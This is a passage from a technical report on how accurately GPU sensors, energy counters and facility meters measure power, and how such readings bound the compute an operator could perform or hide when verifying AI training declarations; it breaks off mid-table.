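Adding more GPUs may not reduce the error from slow logging. In synchronous training, the GPUs change power almost together. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GPUs' power peaks differ by milliseconds. If the monitoring system reads all 10,000 GPUs at the same instant, it gets 10,000 nearly identical samples, and the total has about the same relative sampling error as one GPU. Reading different GPUs at different moments would reduce this error.

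Slow logging can also misrepresent average power if its readings line up with recurring events. *EasyRider* (2026) notes that a cluster's power drops sharply at the end of each training step and every few minutes, often unpredictably, when the job saves a checkpoint, restarts or hits a fault. Suppose a job pauses for 30 seconds on every hour and half hour to save a checkpoint, and the log takes a reading every ten minutes, starting on the hour. The pauses take up one-sixtieth of the time, but a third of the readings fall within them. Polling at slightly random intervals would prevent this.

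By default, the H100 reports a one-second average, which helps with some jobs. If a training step lasts about one second, each reading covers a whole step and comes out close to 450 watts, so even sparse logging gives a good average. If a step lasts ten seconds, each reading usually falls within one phase of the step, and the advantage mostly disappears.

### Whether the energy counter has gaps

The energy counter keeps a running total, so slow polling doesn't miss any energy use. If the logging system fails for an hour, the next reading still includes the energy used during that hour, unless the driver has reloaded in between.

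Researchers disagree about whether the counter includes the 75 milliseconds between the sensor's windows. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training efficiency, says the counter integrates in hardware and is "exact for the purpose", but cites no test. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), on software that speeds up GPU programs, warns that naive use of the counter is unreliable on the A100 and H100 because the sensor measures only about 25 percent of the time. It bases this warning on the Oxford study, which tested power readings, not the counter.

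Other researchers have checked the counter against the GPU's own data. *MelT* (2026), a paper on audio processing, compared the counter with power readings multiplied by running time and found that they matched to within 1 percent. This rules out a large calculation error, but both figures come from the same sensor and could share the same gaps. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, chose the counter as their main measure on H100 and H200 GPUs because the one-second average is too slow for short programs. They ran individual operations repeatedly in half-second windows and accepted a result only if the power calculated from the counter varied by no more than 5 percent between windows. The repeated operation probably drew fairly steady power, and under a steady load a counter with gaps gives the same result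 as one without.

An engineer could settle the question without an external meter by running a square-wave load with a 100-millisecond cycle for a few seconds, dozens of times with random pauses between runs, and reading the counter before and after each run. If the counter adds up only the 25-millisecond windows, the totals should scatter widely, as the Oxford team's energy results did on the A100. If it covers the full time, the totals should be nearly identical.

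One user's test suggests that the energy counter can also undercount when a GPU is idle. In *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user left an RTX 6000 Ada workstation card idle at a reported 32 watts. It should have used 160 joules over five seconds, but the counter rose by only 70 to 100. A second user saw the same behavior and found that the counter rose even less when he requested power readings more often. Gaps between windows are an unlikely cause, since an idle card's power is steady and other cards of the Ada generation average the full 100 milliseconds. The *MelT* result makes an error this large less likely when a GPU is working, but an operator could check by comparing the counter with the power readings during a long job.

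Whether the counter has gaps hardly matters for the total energy of a 90-day run. In the worst case, it adds up the same 78 million windows that an operator would get by logging every instantaneous reading, with a sampling error of 0.006 percent.

### What the 25 percent figure implies for long runs

Yang and colleagues warn in their abstract that the sensor's gaps and other faults can lead to drastic errors in energy estimates, "especially when considering data centres housing tens of thousands of GPUs". But the relative error from the gaps mostly shrinks with scale, because more GPUs and longer runs supply more measurement windows to average over. The warning applies better to the resistor error, but only to the extent that GPUs share the same error.

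Although the sensor measures power only 25 percent of the time, the energy total covers the whole run, because the operator multiplies the average power it reports by the full running time. If a future GPU measured continuously with the same resistors, a 5 percent error in a 90-day total would still be 5 percent.

The gaps do matter for anyone dividing the total among short jobs. For the GPU that alternates between 200 and 700 watts, a job has to run for about 12 seconds before the sampling error falls to 5 percent, and about five minutes before it falls to 1 percent. With one reading a minute, the error takes about two hours to fall to 5 percent and about two days to fall to 1 percent.

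## Do readings agree when one machine is metered at several layers?

A long run averages out a sensor's sampling error but not its bias. Operators can look for bias by metering one machine at two layers, for example at the GPUs and at the server's power supply. The two readings rarely match, even if both meters are accurate, because some of the electricity turns into heat or goes to other equipment between the two meters. When researchers compared layers on three large supercomputers, the readings differed by about 9 to 15 percent, and the reading closer to the chips was sometimes the higher one.

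### One server

*Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, a poster from RWTH Aachen University, compares a server's built-in sensors with an external power analyzer accurate to 0.07 percent. The researchers connected the analyzer to the power supplies of a Dell server with two processors and four GPUs of different models, then ran stress programs on the processors and on one of the GPUs, an A100.

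The server's platform sensor, which measures the whole machine, agreed with the analyzer on the amount of power. But it reports at most once a minute, so a change in load could appear up to a minute late. The processor and GPU sensors responded promptly but missed part of the extra power the load caused. Fans, memory and power supplies also use more electricity when the chips are busy, which probably explains some of the difference.

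Reading the sensors changed the server's power draw. When the server was idle, the change was clearly visible in the analyzer's record once the researchers began reading them. While the server ran a Fourier transform and a physics simulation, reading the GPU sensor lowered the power, which the researchers attribute to the GPU reducing its clock speed. An operator who turns on extra logging only for a comparison may therefore measure a machine that behaves slightly differently from usual.

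Two layers can also nearly agree because errors cancel out. Kocher and colleagues, who compared GPU readings with an analyzer on a server with four H100s, also tested Code Carbon, a widely used tool for estimating the energy and emissions of training. It sums the GPU and processor readings and adds 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory. On this server it added 750 watts for memory, although the researchers put the memory's real power at 12 watts. The excess made up for most of the roughly 800 watts that no component sensor recorded, so the tool's total was at most 10.3 percent too low. Correcting only the memory figure would have made the shortfall far larger. The researchers instead replaced it with a value they had measured while the server calculated prime numbers, which cut the maximum error to 6.6 percent.

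Meters can cover different equipment even within one rack. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes a server with eight H100s that draws power from six outlets on a rack PDU. The rack's cooling door draws power from a second PDU in the rack. The total of both PDUs would therefore include the door's power, which the readings from the server's outlets would exclude.

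### From the chip to the node

*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* compares two sets of sensors in the servers (called nodes) of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. AMD's sensors are inside the GPU package, and HPE, which built the machine, put its own outside. AMD's readings were about 9 percent lower in every benchmark. When AMD's sensor reads 560 watts, HPE's would read about 615.

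The researchers attribute the gap to where the sensors sit. HPE's sensors measure power before a large reduction in voltage and AMD's measure it afterward, and the researchers expected 5 to 10 percent of the power to be lost in between. But HPE's tests found its Frontier sensors accurate only to within 5 percent, so even if AMD's sensors were perfect, the true loss could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 percent.

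The NVIDIA board sensors that Yang and colleagues examined include this loss, so an NVIDIA GPU and an AMD GPU that both report 500 watts may draw different amounts of power from the server.

The researchers also tested Portage, an HPE cluster whose AMD chips combine a processor and a GPU. Two of the four chips in each node share their supply lines with network cards, which draw a constant 30 watts or so. HPE's sensors include that power in the chips' readings, so the researchers subtracted it. It would have added more than 5 percent to the reading of a chip limited to 550 watts.

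The sensors are harder to compare because they respond at different speeds. When the load switched on and off every second, AMD's averaged power reading on Frontier was too slow to reach either the high or the low power level. The researchers instead calculated power from the GPU's energy counter, and compared the sensors only after each reading had settled. For each phase of the load, they define a confidence window that starts after the sensor's delay plus its rise time, and ends before the phase does by the delay plus the fall time. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and rise and fall times of 0.5 seconds each, a ten-second phase leaves 8.8 usable seconds, and a one-second phase leaves none.

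### From the nodes to the switchboard

Node readings leave out equipment that serves many nodes. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024), which simulates Frontier, calculates a rack's power by adding up the power of its 128 nodes and 32 network switches, then accounting for losses in two stages of power conversion. It assumes that each node uses a constant 74 watts for memory, 80 for network cards and 30 for solid-state drives. Adding up only the processors and GPUs would therefore miss 184 watts per node, or about 24 kW per rack.

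The share of a machine's power that node readings miss changes with the load. *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities* (2023) combines measurements and manufacturer's estimates for ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer. Its nodes use about 3,000 of 3,500 kW (86 percent) under load, but about 1,350 of 1,800 kW (75 percent) when idle, because the switches, cooling units and storage draw nearly as much power as they do under load. Dividing the idle node reading by 86 percent would therefore underestimate the machine's total idle power by about 13 percent.

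Data centers also differ in which equipment they count toward a machine's power. *A Global Perspective on Supercomputer Power Provisioning* (Patki, Rountree and colleagues, 2025) lists what the power records of seven supercomputers include. Summit's records come from its switchboards and cover everything, while those of Marconi-100 in Italy cover only processors and GPUs. The records for Perlmutter in California leave out storage and service cabinets, which account for about 5 percent of the system's maximum rated power. Many sites do not say whether their records include the network and storage.

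*Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) measures the gap between wall and node readings on Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Each group of 360 nodes has a wall meter that takes a reading every second, and Sierra's management software records the energy each job uses at its nodes. A separate meter on the switches in one rack measured about 15 watts per node. Power supplies and other losses accounted for a further 15 percent. If a job's nodes averaged 1,500 watts and the 15 percent applied to that figure, the wall meter would show about 1,740 watts per node, including the switches.

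Summit, at Oak Ridge, used the same model of IBM server as Sierra, but its readings differed in the opposite direction. Shin, Oles and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer*, compared the total input power reported by the nodes with the meters on four main switchboards. The node totals were about 129 kW higher per switchboard than the meter readings, and the average difference was 11 percent.

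Conversion losses can't explain this gap, because they would make the switchboard reading higher than the node total. If the switchboard meters were right, any losses between the switchboards and the nodes would mean that the node sensors overstated power by more than 11 percent. Sampling is also an unlikely cause. Each sensor measured for only 500 microseconds every second, but the errors should have largely canceled across thousands of nodes.

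The two records rose and fell together by the same amount, which suggests that the gap between them was a fixed offset. Sensors that read 11 percent high at every load would also have exaggerated each swing by 11 percent. If Summit's 4,626 nodes were divided evenly among its five switchboards, the offset was about 140 watts per node. The average gap differed between switchboards, and Shin and colleagues suspected an external factor but did not identify it. They accepted the discrepancy because they were studying changes in power. An estimate of compute would need a correction because it depends on total power.

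Meta's PSU readings were also too high, though those of the single IBM server described earlier closely matched its PDU outlets.

### Estimating a whole machine from some of its nodes

Metering every node accurately is impractical at most sites, so the Green500 allows operators to meter some nodes and scale up the result. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) tested how well this works. At the time, Level 1, the lowest of the list's three levels of measurement quality, required readings from only 1/64 of the nodes, for as little as a fifth of the test. Of 267 submissions in November 2014, 233 gave derived rather than measured figures, 28 used Level 1 and six used a higher level.

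The researchers collected power data from six large machines, each running a program that loaded its nodes evenly. The standard deviation between nodes, or between GPUs on a machine called Titan, was 1.5 to 2.8 percent of the average. They used this spread to calculate how many randomly chosen nodes an operator needs to meter:

n₀ = (z ÷ λ × σ/μ)²

n = n₀N ÷ (n₀ + N − 1)

λ is the acceptable error, σ/μ is the standard deviation as a share of the average, and N is the number of nodes in the machine. For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. If σ/μ is 2 percent and the acceptable error is 1 percent, n₀ is 15.4, so an operator would meter 16 of 10,000 nodes. On a machine with 84 nodes, like EPFL's Kuma cluster, the operator would still need to meter 14. Reducing the error to 0.5 percent would require metering 62 of 10,000 nodes.

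Metering a fixed share of nodes, such as 1/64, gives much worse estimates for small machines than for large ones. If the spread in power between nodes is 2 percent, metering 4 of 210 nodes estimates total power to within 3.2 percent, while metering 292 of 18,688 estimates it to within 0.2 percent. Scogland and colleagues recommended metering 16 nodes or 10 percent of the machine, whichever is larger. They warn in their abstract that small samples can add errors of 10 to 15 percent, but with the spreads they measured, even four randomly chosen nodes would give errors of only a few percent.

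Operators might not choose which GPUs to meter at random. Each GPU has a preset voltage that depends on the quality of its chip, and in tests on L-CSC, a German cluster with AMD GPUs, the GPUs with higher settings used more power. An operator could look up the settings and meter only the GPUs with low ones. Fans mattered more, as their power varied by over 100 watts per node. After the researchers fixed the fan speed, the remaining spread in efficiency was 1.2 percent.

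The formula also assumes that all nodes do similar work, which is reasonable for one large training job but not for a data center where some servers train models, some answer users' requests and others sit idle. If the spread between servers were 30 percent, an operator would have to meter about 2,570 out of 10,000 to get within 1 percent. The formula does not account for errors in the meters either.

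### Measuring only part of a run

Scogland and colleagues also compared the average power during the whole of a test's core phase, when it does its main computation, with the averages for the first and last fifths. All four machines ran HPL:

| Machine | Length of run | Average power in the core phase | First fifth, compared with the average | Last fifth, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
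| Colosse | 7 hours | 399 kW | 0.2 percent lower | 0.1 percent lower |
| Sequoia | 28 hours | 11,503 kW | 1.1 percent higher | 2.3 percent lower |
| Piz Daint | 1.5 hours | 833 kW | 4.8 percent higher | 16.2 percent lower |
| L-CSC | 1.5 hours | 59 kW | 8.1 percent higher | 20.8 percent lower |

HPL works on a matrix that shrinks as the program solves it, so power falls toward the end. The effect was small on Colosse and Sequoia, which had no GPUs, but L-CSC drew 21 percent less in the last fifth than on average. The rules excluded the first and last tenths of the core phase but let operators choose when to measure within the rest. The team behind the Japanese cluster TSUBAME-KFC reduced its reported power by 10.9 percent by choosing when to measure, and L-CSC could have improved its efficiency score by 23.9 percent. Scogland and colleagues concluded that operators should measure the entire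 core phase.

### The Green500 rules today

A working group on energy-efficient supercomputing, the EE HPC WG, writes the measurement rules, and it adopted both of these recommendations with small changes. EE HPC WG's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, in a release candidate for version 2.0, sets these requirements:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
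| Nodes metered | All nodes, or at least 40 kW, or the largest of 2 kW, a tenth of the nodes and 15 nodes | The largest of 10 kW, an eighth of the nodes and 15 nodes | All |
| Time covered | Entire core phase, at least one minute | Core phase and full run | Core phase and full run, with continuously accumulated energy |
| Other equipment | Network, measured or estimated | Everything the test uses, measured or estimated | Everything the test uses, measured |
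| Meter error | Up to 5 percent | Up to 2 percent | Up to 1 percent, or a revenue-grade meter |

A submission must meet every requirement of a level to qualify for it. Operators who meter only part of a machine must choose that part at random. They must estimate the power of unmetered equipment using the highest figure in the manufacturer's specifications, and they may not subtract the power of unused equipment that shares a meter with the nodes. If they meter after the power supplies, they must add the conversion loss. They can use the manufacturer's figure for this loss at Level 1, but must test one power supply at Level 2 and measure the loss during the run at Level 3.

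The 40 kW option is weak for modern AI clusters because one of Meta's 49.2 kW racks would satisfy it. If racks varied by 2 percent, measuring one randomly chosen rack would estimate the total only to within about 4 percent, and the meter may add another 5 percent error.

The rules also allow less accurate meters if there are enough of them. Nine meters with 3 percent errors count as accurate to 1 percent at Level 3, provided each measures an equal share of the machine. This assumes their errors are independent, but the node sensors on Summit probably shared an error, since their sums were too high by a similar amount at each switchboard.

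Feng (2021), in slides for a Green500 meeting, lists the same shares of the machine for Levels 1 to 3. But in the June 2021 list, 318 of the 500 power figures were derived rather than measured, and only 14 met Level 3.

Measuring at a higher level can lower a machine's efficiency score. Kuma scored 55.0 billion operations per second per watt at Level 2 in 2024 and 53.0 billion at Level 3 in 2025, even though Richart and colleagues had by then found a more efficient power limit for its GPUs, 450 watts instead of 500. Part of the drop is probably because the Level 3 meters had broader coverage.

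### What a gap can mean

The way a gap changes over time and with load helps to identify its cause:

| Cause | Effect on the readings | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion loss | The upper layer reads higher, and the gap grows with load | Compare with the tested efficiency of the power supplies and transformers |
| Equipment outside the lower reading | The upper layer reads higher, often by a nearly constant number of watts | List the equipment and meter it |
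| Sensor bias | Either layer can read higher, by a fixed percentage or a fixed number of watts | Connect a reference meter to some of the devices |
| Clocks that do not match | The gap changes sign when the load rises or falls, and nearly disappears in the total | Line up the records at a sharp change in load |

If the lower layer reads higher for weeks, at least one meter must be wrong, or power must be entering between the two layers, for example from a second feed. Losses and extra equipment can't cause this.

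### Reconciling two layers

An operator can work through these causes in order:

1. List everything that draws power between the two meters, and any other supply that joins there. Meter the larger loads.
2. Find a sharp change in load and shift one record in time until the two match.
3. Average both records over the same intervals, such as the ten seconds used at Summit, or longer if either sensor updates slowly. Discard the intervals around sharp changes.
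4. Plot the upper reading against the lower one at idle and at several steady loads, and fit a straight line.
5. Compare the line's intercept with the power of the constant loads, and its slope with the expected losses.
6. Connect a reference meter to a random sample of the lower-layer devices to find out how much of the remaining gap is sensor bias.

Suppose the sensors in 1,000 AI servers add up to 2.5 MW at idle and 9 MW at full load, while the switchboard meters show 3 MW and 10.02 MW. The gap is 20 percent of the servers' total at idle and 11 percent at full load, but one line fits both:

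upper reading = 0.3 MW + 1.08 × lower reading

If the network switches and other constant loads use 0.3 MW, they explain the intercept. If tests show that conversion losses add 5 percent, about 3 percent of the slope remains unexplained. That remainder could come from a bias in either set of meters, or from unlisted equipment whose power rises with the load, such as fans. The reference meter in the last step would show whether the server sensors are biased.

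An operator who can't meter a load separately can sometimes hold it constant and subtract it. *First Experiences With Validating and Using the Cray Power Management Database Tool* (2014) describes engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre doing this on Piz Daint, where pumps shared a supply with the cabinets that hold the cooling fans. They ran the pumps at a fixed setting that drew 16 kW and subtracted that from the reading.

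The fitted line applies only to the equipment and settings tested. New power supplies, a different fan speed or a software update that changes how a sensor averages its readings could shift the line, so the operator would need to repeat the comparison after each change.

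## How tightly does each layer's reading bound the compute?

An operator who reconciles the meters at two layers may know a cluster's energy use to within a few percent. The GPUs' share of that energy and their energy use per operation are usually less certain.

### Two upper limits

The formula N = fE/e gives an upper limit when f has its highest possible value and e its lowest:

N ≤ f_max × E ÷ e_min

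A second limit does not require a power meter. A cluster can't perform more operations than its chips would at their peak rate:

N ≤ n × R × T

Here n is the number of chips, R is the peak rate of each chip, and T is the length of the period. Both limits hold, so the smaller one is the bound. The energy limit fails if electricity reaches the chips without passing through the meter, and the capacity limit fails if the site has chips that the outsider did not count.

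Suppose a chip's peak rate is 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and its lowest energy per operation is 0.4 picojoules. It needs at least 1,000 watts to run at its peak rate. If a meter shows that the chips averaged 800 watts each, the energy limit is 20 percent below the capacity limit, so the reading lowers the outsider's upper bound on compute. If the meter also measures cooling and networking, it might show 1,800 watts per chip. An outsider who doesn't know how much of that went to the chips would get an energy limit 80 percent above the capacity limit, so the reading would not lower the bound.

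### Meta's power budget

Meta's 150 MW site is a useful test because its engineers published a power budget. The table applies the planning figures from Ardestani and colleagues to the 83,000 GPUs at the site:

| Use | Planning figure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 960 W per GPU | 79.7 MW |
| Other equipment in the GPU racks | 49.2 kW per rack, less the GPUs | 33.8 MW |
| Network switches between racks | 11.1 kW per pair of racks | 12.8 MW |
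| Storage and other supporting servers | 10 percent of server power | 11.3 MW |
| Liquid-cooling racks | 3 percent of server power | 3.4 MW |
| Reserve labeled "region turn-up power" | 10 MW | 10 MW |

The rows add up to 151 MW, slightly more than the site's 150 MW. Meta's plan lets the allocations exceed 150 MW by up to 8 percent.

If all the GPUs ran at 960 watts for 90 days, they would use 172 GWh, or 53 percent of the 324 GWh that the site uses at a constant 150 MW. At Meta's later limit of 1,020 watts, they would use 183 GWh. These are planning figures rather than measurements, and actual consumption would be lower whenever a job paused or a server was out of service.

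The GPUs' share of their racks' power is uncertain too. The planners estimated the power of each component in a rack, allowing for how heavily it would typically run, and got a total of 55,966 watts. If every component draws its estimated power, the 36 GPUs use 34,560 watts of this, or 62 percent. Because the components rarely all peak together, Meta provisioned only 49,200 watts per rack. The GPUs would use 70 percent of that if they ran at their limit while the other equipment stayed well below its estimate. An outsider who added up the components' maximum ratings would get 72,124 watts per rack and a GPU share of only 48 percent.

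It is also unclear whether the 150 MW includes cooling for the buildings. Ardestani and colleagues call the site a 150 MW data center, but in their mathematical model they define its total power as the budget for computing equipment. The site has 60 main switchboards, and Meta previously planned for 2.5 MW of computing equipment on each, which totals exactly 150 MW. The 0.3 MW per switchboard for cooling and other machinery would add 18 MW. If the grid meter recorded 168 MW, the GPUs' share would be 47 percent instead of 53.

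### The limits for Meta's cluster over 90 days

The capacity limit depends on the GPU's peak rate, which varies with the number format. NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet (2026) lists 5 × 10^15 operations per second for each GPU in 16-bit floating point (FP16), a common format for training. That figure assumes sparse data, which contains enough zeros that the chip can skip half the operations. For ordinary, dense data, the peak is half that, 2.5 × 10^15. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gets the same figure by multiplying the GPU's 148 processing units by 8,192 operations per unit per clock cycle and a clock speed of 2,062 megahertz.

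The peak rate doubles each time the numbers get half as long:

| Format | Dense peak rate per GPU | Energy per operation at the peak rate and 1,200 W | Capacity limit for 83,000 GPUs over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.5 × 10^15 per second | 0.48 pJ | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 5 × 10^15 per second | 0.24 pJ | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 10 × 10^15 per second | 0.12 pJ | 6.5 × 10^27 |

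An outsider who doesn't know the format would have to use the last row, a limit four times higher than in the first.

Calculating the energy limit requires the GPU's lowest energy per operation, which is harder to establish. The third column divides the chip's highest configurable power by its peak rate, but the true minimum may be lower because a chip may use less power on some data or at a lower voltage. The H100 shows how much lower it could be. Its 700 watts and dense peak rate of 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second imply 0.71 pJ per FP16 operation, whereas *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), a method for estimating language models' energy use, assumes 0.52 pJ for the arithmetic alone. If the GB200's minimum were lower by the same proportion, it would be about 0.35 pJ.

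The table gives both limits for FP16, in units of 10^27 operations:

| Limit | If the minimum is 0.48 pJ | If the minimum is 0.35 pJ |
|---|---|---|
| Grid meter, all 324 GWh assumed to reach the GPUs | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| GPU energy only, 172 GWh | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Capacity, with no power meter | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The grid reading alone does not improve on the capacity limit in either column, because it includes so much energy that did not go to the GPUs. It would lower the bound only if the outsider could show that the GPUs use at least 0.72 pJ per operation. For a reading at the GPUs, the threshold is 0.38 pJ, so that reading lowers the bound by a fifth in the first column and not at all in the second. Whether the GPU reading has any effect therefore depends on which of the two plausible values of e is used.

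Metering is more informative when a site uses little power. If Meta's site averaged 30 MW over the 90 days, the grid meter would record 65 GWh. Even if an outsider assumed that all of that energy reached the GPUs and that each operation used 0.35 pJ, the energy limit would be 6.7 × 10^26 operations, about 40 percent of the capacity limit. A grid meter can therefore show that a large cluster was mostly unused, but it is much less useful for estimating how heavily a busy cluster was used.

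The outsider would also need to know which chips the site has. Meta's planners estimated that the same 150 MW could have supported 108,000 H100s. Their capacity limit over 90 days would be about 8.3 × 10^26, half that of the 83,000 GB200s, but the grid meter would record the same 324 GWh for either cluster.

### Measuring energy per operation on an A100

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation can vary on a single GPU. They ran matrix multiplications on an A100 and calculated the exact number of operations from the size of the matrices. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, six patterns of values, and two arrangements of the data in memory. Each measurement lasted about 1.5 seconds, and they divided the energy used by the number of operations.

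| Condition | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| All formats | 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation | 25 |
| FP16 only | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation | 2.0 |
| Idle power | 62.9 to 96.2 W | 1.5 |

The number format had the largest effect, typically changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, with 8-bit integers using the least energy and 32-bit floating point the most. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because circuits use power when their bits switch between 0 and 1, and some values cause more switching. The arrangement of the data in memory changed the energy by only 4 percent.

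Voltage also matters because the energy needed to switch a circuit is proportional to the square of the voltage. The team could not measure this effect because the computing platform did not let them fix the GPU's clock speed, which determines its voltage, and the clock stayed within about 3 percent throughout the test. From the physics of the chips, they estimate that voltage could change the energy per operation by a further factor of about 1.5, which could widen the full range within FP16 from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3.

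The team read the energy from the A100's own counter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so they assumed a tolerance of 5 percent. If the sensor read 5 percent low, all the energy values in the table would be too low by the same percentage, but the ratios in the last column would not change. Gaps between the sensor's windows probably mattered little because the load was steady during each measurement. The team also measured three more A100s of the same model, and the ends of the ranges agreed to within 2 to 3 percent.

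### Idle power

Some of a GPU's energy does no computing at all. Kimpson and colleagues separate it out by treating the total energy as two parts:

E = r × N + E₀

E₀ is the energy the chip would use without doing any operations, and r is the extra energy for each operation. They measured r for FP16 by varying the number of matrix multiplications run in a fixed ten-second period. Each extra operation used 0.77 pJ with all-zero matrices. Dividing the total energy by the total operations gave a figure 0.39 pJ higher, so idle energy made up about a third of the average energy per operation.

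Idle power depends on what the GPU was doing beforehand. The lowest reading, 62.9 watts, came from a cold card before any program had started to use it. The highest, 96.2 watts, came just after heavy computation, and power fell to 76.5 watts over the next four measurements. An outsider who saw only the total energy would not know which value to subtract.

The error is modest for a busy chip but large for a lightly used one. If an A100 averages 300 watts, subtracting the idle power leaves between 204 and 237 watts for computation, a difference of 14 percent. If it averages 110 watts, between 14 and 47 watts remain, and the highest estimate of the number of operations is more than three times the lowest.

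A large cluster can also draw more power while idle than it would need to reach a government reporting threshold for training compute. US Executive Order 14110, in force from 2023 until early 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. At 0.35 pJ each, that many operations would take 9.7 GWh, or a constant 4.5 MW for 90 days. If Meta's 83,000 GB200s had the same idle power as the A100, together they would draw between 5 and 8 MW without doing any work. Unless much of the site were switched off, its grid meter could not show that the operator had stayed below 10^26 operations.

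### Memory traffic and the data being processed

The A100 tests used large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. Other programs fetch more data from memory for each operation, and fetching data costs far more energy than arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (2026), a model for predicting the energy that language models use, assumes these costs for an A100:

- 0.70 pJ for an FP16 operation in the units designed for matrix multiplication
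- 12.97 pJ for an FP16 operation in the general-purpose vector units
- 104.88 pJ for each byte fetched from the GPU's main memory

A program that performs 1,000 matrix operations for each byte it fetches would use about 0.8 pJ per operation, including the memory access. At 100 operations per byte, it would use 1.7 pJ, and at 10 operations per byte, 11.2 pJ. Two programs could therefore use the same energy in the same format while one performed more than ten times as many operations as the other. Kimpson and colleagues expect their 4 percent figure for memory arrangement to be much larger for a program that relies heavily on memory.

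Data values affect power on other GPUs too. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse changed only the numbers in their matrices, not the sizes, and found a notable change in power. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance*, a user reported that an H100 reached only about 400 × 10^12 operations per second on ordinary data, against a published peak of 756 × 10^12. The card was running at its 350-watt limit and had slowed its clock to 1 gigahertz. With matrices of zeros, it ran at 1.75 gigahertz and exceeded 700 × 10^12 operations per second.

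This is one user's test, but it shows that the capacity limit can also be loose, because the card's power limit held it to about half its published peak on ordinary data. The A100 in the study by Kimpson and colleagues reached 79 percent of its FP16 peak.

Operators can also change the energy per operation by adjusting the power limit, as in Meta's planning simulations. An outsider with a detailed description of the work could estimate much of this variation. Across 151 tests with known models, *TokenJoule*'s predictions of memory traffic and matrix operations differed from the GPUs' activity counters by an average of 3.3 percent on the A100 and 6.6 percent on the H100. Predicting energy is harder. Some studies multiply a model's operation count by a published efficiency figure, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) cautions that this method's accuracy in practical workloads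 is uncertain.

### What a perfect meter leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated the most undeclared compute that these variations could hide from an outsider checking an operator's declaration against the energy reading. They assumed that the meter had no error and that the outsider had already confirmed that the declared work ran, and in the declared format. As in the earlier calculation, the maximum is the smaller of an energy limit and a capacity limit.

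The limit on undeclared compute is the ratio of the most that could go undetected to what the GPU could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. For an A100 with declared work in FP16, the limit is 1.16, so the reading can't exclude undeclared compute slightly greater than the chip's full FP16 capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip performs operations in some other formats faster than in FP16.

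The 1.16 is a worst case that combines the least favorable value of every uncertain quantity, and a real chip may not be able to reach all of those values at once. In tests on a second A100, the researchers showed that the undeclared amount could be at least 0.41, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16. When they replaced NVIDIA's published peak rates with the rates their own programs reached, the worst case fell to 0.91.

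Extra information reduces the limit more than a better meter could. Each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it:

| Information available in addition to the energy reading | Largest undeclared compute, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy per operation of the declared work, found by running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 |
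| General type of any undeclared work | 0.071 |
| Narrower range for idle power | 0.059 |

The second row also requires the outsider to know what clock speed the operator's chips ran at. Kimpson and colleagues write that no available method can establish this, and that without it the limit would stay at about 1. The row also assumes that the energy per operation on the two sets of hardware differs by no more than 0.05 pJ, slightly more than the team saw between A100s of the same model. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which might occur between different kinds of hardware, would put the limit at about 0.54.

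The third row depends on measurements of two configurations of part of one language model, and the researchers do not claim that every useful program would need as much energy. About 70 percent of the final limit of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about idle power. Measuring idle power directly would reduce the limit to 0.030.

All these results come from A100s in a single cluster, and the researchers do not extend them to a whole facility. If the final figure applied to Meta's cluster, 5.9 percent of its capacity would equal about 4,900 GPUs, roughly six times the 800 that could escape notice when an outsider compares the site's submeters with its revenue meter. A real meter on the power supply would also record conversion losses and cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

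### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues propose a more practical way to check declarations, which they call compute accounting. The outsider estimates the total compute used at a site and how much of it the operator's declared work accounts for. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, little is left for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a similar process in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

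Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to do the comparison:

- Count the hours for which the chips were active, and calculate how many of those hours the declared work needed.
- Estimate the number of hardware operations from power and other measurements, and compare it with the number of model operations declared.
- Check how many of the active chip-hours show the physical pattern, such as power over time, that the declared work should produce.

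In the first method, the outsider calculates:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose the operator of Meta's cluster declares a training run of 5 × 10^26 model operations in FP16. The cluster has 179 million GPU-hours available in 90 days, and each GPU can perform up to 9 × 10^18 operations per hour. The share of the cluster's time that the run explains depends on the utilization the outsider assumes:

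| Assumed utilization | GPU-hours explained | Share of the cluster's time |
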